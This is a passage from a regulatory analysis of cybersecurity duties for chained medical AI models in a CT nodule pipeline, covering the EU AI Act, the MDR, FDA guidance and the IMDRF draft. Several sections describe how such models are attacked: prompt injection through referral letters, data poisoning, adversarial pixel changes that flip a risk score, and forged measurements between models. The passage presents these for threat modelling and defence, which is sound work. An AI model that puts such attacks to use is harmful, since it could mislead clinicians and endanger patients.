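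The guidance is old for this subject. MDCG last revised it in July 2020, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) still listed that revision in August 2026. The guidance's chapters contain no specific advice on trained models. NEMECYS, an EU-funded project, applied the guidance in four case studies and recommended changes for the next revision. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports that experts and companies had already found several limitations in practice. Notified bodies also want an update, as their association, Team-NB, wrote in its *Letter on cybersecurity* (2026).

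### Three parts of the AI Act that apply to interfaces

**Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that places the system on the market) has to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

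- poisoning of the training data, or of pretrained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err, which includes evasion
- attacks on confidentiality, such as attempts to extract training data
- flaws in the model.

The article doesn't name prompt injection. The second item probably covers it, since a sentence in a referral letter can be an input designed to cause D to make a mistake.

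The altered diameter at interface 4 is a harder case. It changes C's output, but the attacker exploits a weakness in the hospital's orchestrator, and C's model works correctly. C's maker might argue that the weakness isn't in its system. A notified body could reply that accepting unsigned measurements is itself a vulnerability in C. The second reading seems better, because C's maker can require a signature but doesn't control the orchestrator.

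Article 15 also applies when there is no attacker. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. This would cover B's error in outlining only the dense core of a nodule, although the article doesn't specify how C should detect it.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after sale, but the article doesn't specify which events medical devices should log. For interface 4, a useful entry would contain the time, the examination code, the diameter received, the versions of B and C, the result of the signature check and the score.

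If B logged 14 millimetres and C logged 4, comparing the entries would reveal the change, but Article 12 doesn't require two companies to use a common reference or compare their logs. The examination code and nonce in B's signed message could serve as the reference, though someone would still have to compare the logs.

The Act generally requires providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Data poisoning could go unnoticed for longer, so this may be too short. Longer storage creates a privacy risk, which C's maker could reduce by logging measurements and codes without the images.

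**Annex IV** requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the system's architecture, including how its software components build on or feed into each other. Where applicable, the documentation must also explain how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. For the product made of A and B, the first requirement covers interface 3 and the second covers interface 4.

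In this respect Annex IV goes further than FDA's 2025 draft, which suggests a diagram only of the models inside one device. C's maker would have to describe how C interacts with both B and D, but nothing else about them. The Act doesn't require anyone to describe the whole chain from the image archive to the signed report.

### When the AI Act applies to medical devices

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union delayed the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The law firm CMS also gives the 2028 date for AI in medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

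A version of C already on the market by then would fall under the high-risk rules only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If public hospitals count as public authorities, C's maker could therefore have to meet that deadline even if the design stays the same.

The Parliament and Council left the wording of Articles 12 and 15 and Annex IV unchanged, but the duties in them may still be reduced for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. It must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work by 1 August 2027.

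An AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The makers of A, B and C can't use this route because the Act excludes medical devices.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the MDR that would make it the main framework for AI in medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains. Team-NB welcomes the related plans to clarify section 17.4 and involve ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and wants the existing medical device authorities to keep making decisions about patient safety and the availability of devices. The revision still appears to be a proposal, so it is a poor basis for planning C's documentation.

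### How one technical file can serve both laws

Article 11 of the AI Act provides for a single set of technical documentation that contains what both the AI Act and the MDR require. The MDCG and the EU's AI Board confirmed this approach in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers. Emergo by UL (2025), a regulatory consultancy, notes that manufacturers don't need separate management systems for the two laws.

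For interface 4, the file would contain one diagram, one threat table and one set of test reports. An index would link each legal requirement to the relevant page. For example, the test in which someone changes a digit and resends B's message could support both section 18.8 of the MDR and Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker would then have to correct the description in only one place when it updates C.

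OpenRegulatory stresses that the combined file must still cover both laws fully. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a file that covers only physical injury would be incomplete. For example, stealing training data may not physically harm any patient, but it is still a confidentiality attack under Article 15.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements also become part of the device's normal conformity assessment. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices have 18 months from July 2026 to apply for designation under the AI Act. That deadline falls roughly six months before the new duties begin, so manufacturers should ask early whether their notified body plans to apply.

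### The IMDRF draft

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, issued a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) that covers the whole life of an AI device. Regulators may adopt parts of the draft, but it is neither regulation nor guidance.

Its security section recommends threat modelling, attention to interoperability, and control over data suppliers and the people who label data. It also warns that a team may mistake poisoning for performance drift. If C slowly begins to underrate one type of nodule, its maker should investigate the data's source before retraining, because retraining on the same poisoned source could make the problem worse.

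Other sections are just as relevant to interfaces:

- **Models from other companies.** If D's host builds on a general-purpose language model, it should assess the supplier, the model's origin and version history, how often it changes, and how long support will last.
- **Installation.** The manufacturer should verify each connection in the real hospital. In the draft's example, a health record labels its fields differently than the developers expected, so someone has to correct the mapping.
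- **Finding the cause of a failure.** The system should help the manufacturer tell whether a fault came from the model or from other software.
- **Logs.** Useful entries include inputs, outputs, times, user actions and model versions. For language models, the draft adds prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards.
- **Testing.** The draft suggests stress tests and red teaming, in which a team deliberately looks for weaknesses.

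The IMDRF draft suggests hosting a device locally where possible and releasing updates only in batches, to reduce opportunities for unwanted access. Moving C into the hospital would remove an internet connection but give the hospital another server to secure. Releasing updates in batches, like staging releases, can delay urgent security fixes.

The draft covers devices that contain several models, but doesn't discuss devices that take input from another manufacturer's model. In a passage about models that keep learning after release, it makes the legal manufacturer mainly responsible for validating input data. The same principle would be sensible for C, even though C doesn't learn from the measurements it receives.

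IMDRF has consulted on the draft, and its working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, still listed the framework as current work in August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### IEC 81001-5-1

The draft cites IEC 62304, the general standard for developing medical software, but not IEC 81001-5-1, a 2021 international standard for the security of health software. IEC 81001-5-1 adds security activities to IEC 62304. It adapts an industrial standard, IEC 62443-4-1, whose eight practices also appear in MDCG's guidance. A manufacturer that follows IEC 81001-5-1 will therefore do much of what MDCG recommends.

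The standard calls for layered defences, secure interfaces and a security review of the design. The manufacturer also has to identify threats, test whether its controls stop them, and manage conflicts of interest between developers and testers. At interface 4, the team would therefore examine how C authenticates B's message and whether a second control remains if the signature check fails.

IEC 81001-5-1 is a good basis for the ordinary software around the models, but it was not written specifically for trained models. A team could follow it carefully and never ask whether C's maker had tested outlines from B. Article 15 requires additional work on poisoning and evasion.

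### The interface 4 record in both files

The table compares the invented record for C with US and EU expectations. Both columns mix legal duties with non-binding guidance, and the AI Act's duties don't begin until 2028. The last three rows cover information the record doesn't yet contain.

| Field | US file | EU file | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, content and protocol | Yes | Yes: data-stream matrix and Annex IV | EU: a label for data, code or commands |
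| Access, roles and authentication | Yes | Yes: MDR and MDCG guidance | EU: a fixed list of details |
| Keys, sessions and handoffs | Yes, in detail | Mainly under general security duties | EU: a specific question about each handoff |
| Unused functions and default settings | Yes | Yes: MDCG recommends disabling unused ports and using the most secure defaults | EU: equal detail on disabled functions |
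| Behaviour on failure | Yes | Yes: MDCG guidance and Article 15 | Both: a specific check for an orchestrator that hides failures |
| Assumptions | Yes | Yes, including in the instructions for use | Both: confirmation that the hospital meets them |
| SBOM entries | Yes, required by law | Suggested by MDCG | EU: an explicit SBOM duty in the MDR |
| Model versions | Useful, but not on FDA's list for each path | Yes: Annex IV and MDR section 23.4(q) | US: a prompt to name compatible versions of B |
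| Definition and unit | Useful, but not on the list | Indirectly, through safe interoperability | Both: an explicit request for the definition of each value |
| Valid range and tested conditions | Range checks only | Yes: performance limits and restrictions on combinations | US: conditions tested with B |
| Uncertainty and agreement between fields | Useful, but not on the list | Indirectly, through Article 15 | Both: a duty for B to send a margin of error |
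| *To add:* event logs | Yes: description in the labelling | Yes: Article 12 | Both: a reference shared by B and C |
| *To add:* cloud storage | Partly: global system view | Yes: MDCG guidance | Record: what C stores, where and how |
| *To add:* controls against poisoning and evasion | Yes, but only in FDA's 2025 draft | Yes: Article 15 | Record: a link to C's training and robustness tests |

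## Who answers for a boundary between two manufacturers' models, and what happens when one changes?

At interface 4, a measurement passes from one company's product to another's. How B and C came to be connected determines who has to analyse that crossing. In the CT pipeline as described so far, neither company has to analyse the whole crossing.

### Three ways to connect B and C

In the simplest arrangement, the manufacturer of A and B licenses C and sells all three models as one product. C is then a third-party component, and its weaknesses count as weaknesses of the whole product. FDA recommends in its February 2026 guidance that the manufacturer assess every piece of software for security risk, whoever wrote it. The quality management rules also require manufacturers to ensure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's requirements, so the manufacturer of A and B can make a signature check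 in C a condition of purchase.

FDA also wants a plan for updating or replacing a component if its support ends. It mentions escrow as one precaution, where an outside party holds a copy of the source code. The code alone would be little use for a trained model, so the escrow agreement should also cover C's weights and preferably its training data.

In the second arrangement, used in the CT pipeline, the hospital buys two separately cleared products and joins them through its orchestrator. Two US terms affect how far each maker has to look beyond its own product. "Medical device system" comes from FDA guidance, which is only a recommendation. It covers whatever a device connects to, so the threat models for B and C should each include the other product and the orchestrator. "Related systems" comes from the statute, section 524B, which requires processes that give reasonable assurance that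 "the device and related systems are cybersecure".

FDA seems to read this as not requiring C's maker to secure B. Its examples are mainly things the manufacturer controls, such as update servers, along with connections to hospital networks. A footnote limits the evaluation of related systems to what is needed to show that the device stays secure while it interacts with them. On this reading, C's maker has to protect C against false measurements but doesn't have to repair B. FDA's list of examples is open-ended, so this limit isn't certain.

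Both makers' files would therefore describe interface 4, each from its own end, and both would treat the orchestrator as someone else's product. FDA calls device security a responsibility shared by manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients, but its guidance doesn't divide up the work at a crossing like this one. In practice, the hospital has to:

- confirm that C accepts measurements from its version of B
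- secure the orchestrator and its credentials
- test the joined products before use and after each change
- clear the list of dropped cases and compare the logs
- name someone who can switch the connection off.

A large teaching hospital might manage this, but a small one may have nobody with the skills. If C's manual made the hospital responsible for "verifying all inputs", the manual would probably not meet FDA's conditions for transferring a risk, described earlier, because the hospital has no practical way to verify every diameter.

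In the third arrangement, C's maker stops running its own model and sends each nodule to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Interface 4 looks the same to the hospital, but the data now crosses another boundary behind it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, FDA is clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. C's maker therefore answers for the score, although it may not know what data the model learned from or when the vendor will replace it. If the hospital connected B to a general-purpose model itself, there might be no device manufacturer at that end, and the hospital would have to do the whole analysis.

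### What each party needs from the others

The makers of B and C have no contract with each other, but the hospital buys from both. Its purchase contracts are therefore the most practical place to require them to exchange information.

| Item | Who supplies it | What it should cover at interface 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface list | Both makers | B's output fields, with units and definitions, and the versions and message formats that C accepts |
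| Security disclosure | Both makers | Which checks are on, and which settings the hospital could change at the cost of more risk |
| Version pinning | C's maker | A promise that C 3.0 will keep scoring until the hospital agrees to switch |
| Notice of changes | Whoever makes the change | The new version's base model, thresholds and most influential inputs, and its answers on a shared set of test cases |
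| Logs | Both makers and the hospital | Examination code, model versions, and the value sent or received |
| Vulnerability reports | Whoever learns of the flaw | Affected versions, and what to do until a fix arrives |

A notice that promises only "improved accuracy" would be almost useless to the maker of the next model.

FDA's labelling suggestions cover part of this exchange, and FDA notes that a standard form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2), may meet several of them. But labelling goes to the hospital, so C's maker learns about B only if the hospital or B's maker passes the information on. A confidentiality clause could prevent that, and the hospital should check for one before signing a contract.

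Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and change notices with their model vendors now. Pinning gives the hospital time to test a new version, but it can delay security fixes, as a staged release can. The contract could therefore allow urgent fixes at short notice and require longer notice for anything that alters the scores.

Pinning also increases the number of versions in use. Three versions each of A, B and C make 27 possible combinations. FDA recommends that manufacturers assess each flaw for every version still in use, including versions they no longer sell, but C's maker controls only its own three. That maker could support a single combination, as in the record for interface 4, though then a hospital couldn't install a security fix for A until C's maker had tested it. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a new release of A if it gives identical results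 on a shared set of scans.

### The same diagram with a different model

When a change to a cyber device requires a new submission, FDA expects full security documentation if the change may affect cybersecurity. Examples are a new encryption algorithm, a new connection or a different way of delivering updates. FDA expects less for changes it considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a new material, a new sterilisation method, or an algorithm change that does not alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity.

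For a change in the second group, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier plan for handling flaws and summarise any revisions. It also states whether the device has critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, describes how it fixed any uncontrolled risks since the last authorisation, and supplies an SBOM. It doesn't have to send a new threat model or new architecture views.

Retraining C appears to fit FDA's algorithm example. Suppose C 3.0 and C 4.0 are neural networks with the same structure, and both receive B's measurements and the matching image regions. C 3.0 relies mostly on the diameter, but after retraining, C 4.0 relies mostly on the pixels because that made it more accurate on the maker's test scans. The servers, ports, certificates and message format stay the same.

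An attacker can now make tiny changes to the scan before it reaches B, chosen so that B still finds the nodule and correctly measures it at 14 millimetres. C 3.0 would have returned a high score because of the diameter, but C 4.0 could return a low one because of the altered pixels. B's signature is genuine, and the diameter is within range and agrees with the outline, so every check in the interface 4 record passes. The record has no row for this threat because the threat hardly existed when C's maker wrote the record.

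Retraining can also make a previously adequate check too loose. C rejects a job if the stated diameter differs from the outline by more than 1 millimetre. Suppose the hospital arranges early follow-up when a score reaches 10%, and both versions of C give a 9-millimetre nodule a score of 14%. If someone with B's signing key changes the diameter to 8 millimetres, the message still passes the check. C 3.0 lowers the score to 12%, and the patient still gets early follow-up. C 4.0 might respond more sharply near that size and return 8%, in which case the patient would miss it.

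Another problem is that C's maker may not hear that B has been replaced. Suppose B 5.0 starts from a public base network and B 4.2 did not. An attacker can now practise on the public network, as in the experiments on SAM described earlier. If C uses the same network, one altered scan might mislead both models. FDA considers changes in the technology around a device when it reviews a 510(k), but C's maker files nothing because C hasn't changed.

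### The case for FDA's rule

FDA's approach still has good arguments behind it. Most algorithm changes don't give an outsider a new way into a hospital's network, and reviewers have limited time. If every retraining required a full set of views, manufacturers might retrain less often, even when the new version would resist attacks better. The shorter list also applies only to the security part of the submission, so the manufacturer still has to show that the changed model is safe and effective.

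FDA says only that such changes "could" be unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change. Its advice to keep the threat model up to date, described earlier, still applies. The shorter list therefore reduces what C's maker sends to FDA but not what it should analyse, a difference that a busy manufacturer could easily miss.

The rule seems to suit ordinary network attacks but not some attacks on trained models. FDA's 2025 draft on AI devices lists evasion and data poisoning as cybersecurity risks, and an algorithm change can affect a model's resistance to both. It would probably be enough for the manufacturer to add a short statement of whether the base model or the most influential inputs have changed, and how the new version performs against the attacks used to test the old one. For C 4.0, this might take one page, and it would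 show whether reviewers need to look further.

### Where change control plans fit

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer agree on certain changes with FDA in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them, and FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Changes that stay within the plan need no new submission. Covington notes that plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

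C's maker could use a plan for yearly retraining on new scans. C 4.0 would pass a plan that tested only accuracy, so the plan should also require each new version to pass a fixed set of attack tests, including scans with altered pixels. Keeping some of the attacks secret from the developers would make it harder to tune the model to the test. The maker could also commit to telling hospitals which inputs now influence the score most.

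A plan is much less useful for changes that the manufacturer doesn't make. C's maker can't schedule the release of B 5.0 or predict what a model vendor will do next year. It could describe in advance how it would test a new version of B, but it would then need an early copy from a company it has no contract with.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the performance of a generative AI device may drift without a distinct change, whereas the quality rules rely on a design change to trigger verification after release. Lenz thinks change control plans could help and that the quality rules may also need updating.

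### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

FDA raised several of these problems in its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and it doesn't address whether FDA would need new legal powers. It applies most directly to D.

*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists three sources of change: the manufacturer's own updates or retraining, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model. FDA is considering responses ranging from recording the change in the manufacturer's quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before it takes effect, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one option.

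The third source is the hardest to manage because D's host may not know that anything has changed. FDA asks which contracts and technical controls could help. In October 2024, Innolitics had asked the agency whether repeating a performance test every night, much like the daily check suggested earlier for C, would be enough to detect an unannounced change by a cloud vendor. But a language model's answers can vary from run to run, so D's host has to allow some difference in the results, which could hide a small change.

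An update that looks harmless can break a safeguard. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model may affect a device's refusals, content policies and output format. If D's output changed from "14 mm" to "1.4 cm", the software that compares the draft with B's measurement might flag every report. Radiologists would soon learn to ignore the flags, and an attacker could then change the number with less chance of being discovered.

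To check a changed device, FDA mainly proposes repeating the tests done before sale. The paper proposes ten groups of tests, including one for prompt injection, according to Innolitics. A new version of D could therefore be tested for prompt injection again even if its diagram stayed the same. The proposed list would clearly improve on the shorter one in the cybersecurity guidance, at least for generative devices. B and C, which generate no text, would not benefit directly.

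FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential master file in which a foundation model's developer could describe the model to the agency. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions with the developer's permission. It might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails, the availability of audit logs, and commitments to give notice of updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and D's host would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

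This would help FDA more than the other parties. D's host could cite the file without having read it, and the hospital would learn nothing from it. A commitment to give notice is useful only if the notice reaches D's host, so the host still needs that commitment in a contract. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer with many medical customers might take part to win business, but one that earns very little from healthcare could reasonably decline.

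FDA asks whether extra evaluation is needed for agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Its proposed tests include checking whether an agent recognises tool errors and stops to involve a person before taking an irreversible action. FDA also notes that some agentic systems may not be medical devices.

Suppose the hospital replaced its orchestrator with an agent that decides which models to call for each patient. Interface 4 might exist for one patient and not for the next, and the agent might send B's outlines to a model whose maker never tested them. Because a fixed diagram couldn't describe this pipeline, the threat model would have to cover every call the agent has permission to make. Whoever sets those permissions would have to answer for the combinations of models they allow.

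### Competing comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

Groups that represent healthcare providers want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is persuasive for a single product, since D's host can run thousands of tests that no hospital could afford. It is less persuasive for a chain assembled by a hospital, because D's host may never have seen B's measurements or the hospital's referral letters. It would be fairer for each developer to answer for its model's behaviour and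 for giving notice of changes, and for the hospital to answer for the combination it chose.

The response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, is *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which concentrates on limiting the regulatory burden. FDA's paper proposes rating risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this in principle but doesn't want the rating to become a new classification system. It warns that abrupt cutoffs would encourage manufacturers to design devices to fit the categories rather than to address the actual risk. That could happen with model changes if a small difference in rating decided whether a new version of D needed FDA's permission.

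The Chamber also wants the rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output. For D, that would count the radiologist as a safeguard, but the mammography experiment described earlier suggests that this safeguard deserves limited credit.

Another dispute is about when manufacturers should supply evidence. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before sale measures only one version of a model. As a consultancy for device makers, it has a commercial interest in lower costs before sale. Lenz observes that FDA's device centre has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. For security, monitoring should supplement attack tests before sale, because it is good at detecting that a vendor has replaced a model but poor at detecting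 an attack on one patient.

FDA may take a long time to settle these questions. Its first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. Until FDA settles them, hospitals and manufacturers have to decide for themselves when a change is large enough to review.

### When to reopen the threat model

The team doesn't need to repeat the whole analysis after every change. It can usually start with the records that mention the changed part, then follow the data forward to the signed report. These events should prompt at least that much:

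- A supplier retrains or replaces a model, changes its base model, or retires a pinned version.
- A model begins to use an input that it previously ignored, or a threshold changes.
- D's standing instructions, reference store or safety filters change.
- The hospital changes the orchestrator, adds or removes a model, or introduces a fallback.
- A model gains a new tool or permission.
- The pipeline starts to receive scans or notes from a new type of scanner, clinic or patient group.
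- Someone publishes a flaw in a component, or an attack on a base model that the pipeline uses.
- Rejections, scores or corrections by radiologists shift without an explanation.
- A supplier ends support, moves its service to another host or changes owner.
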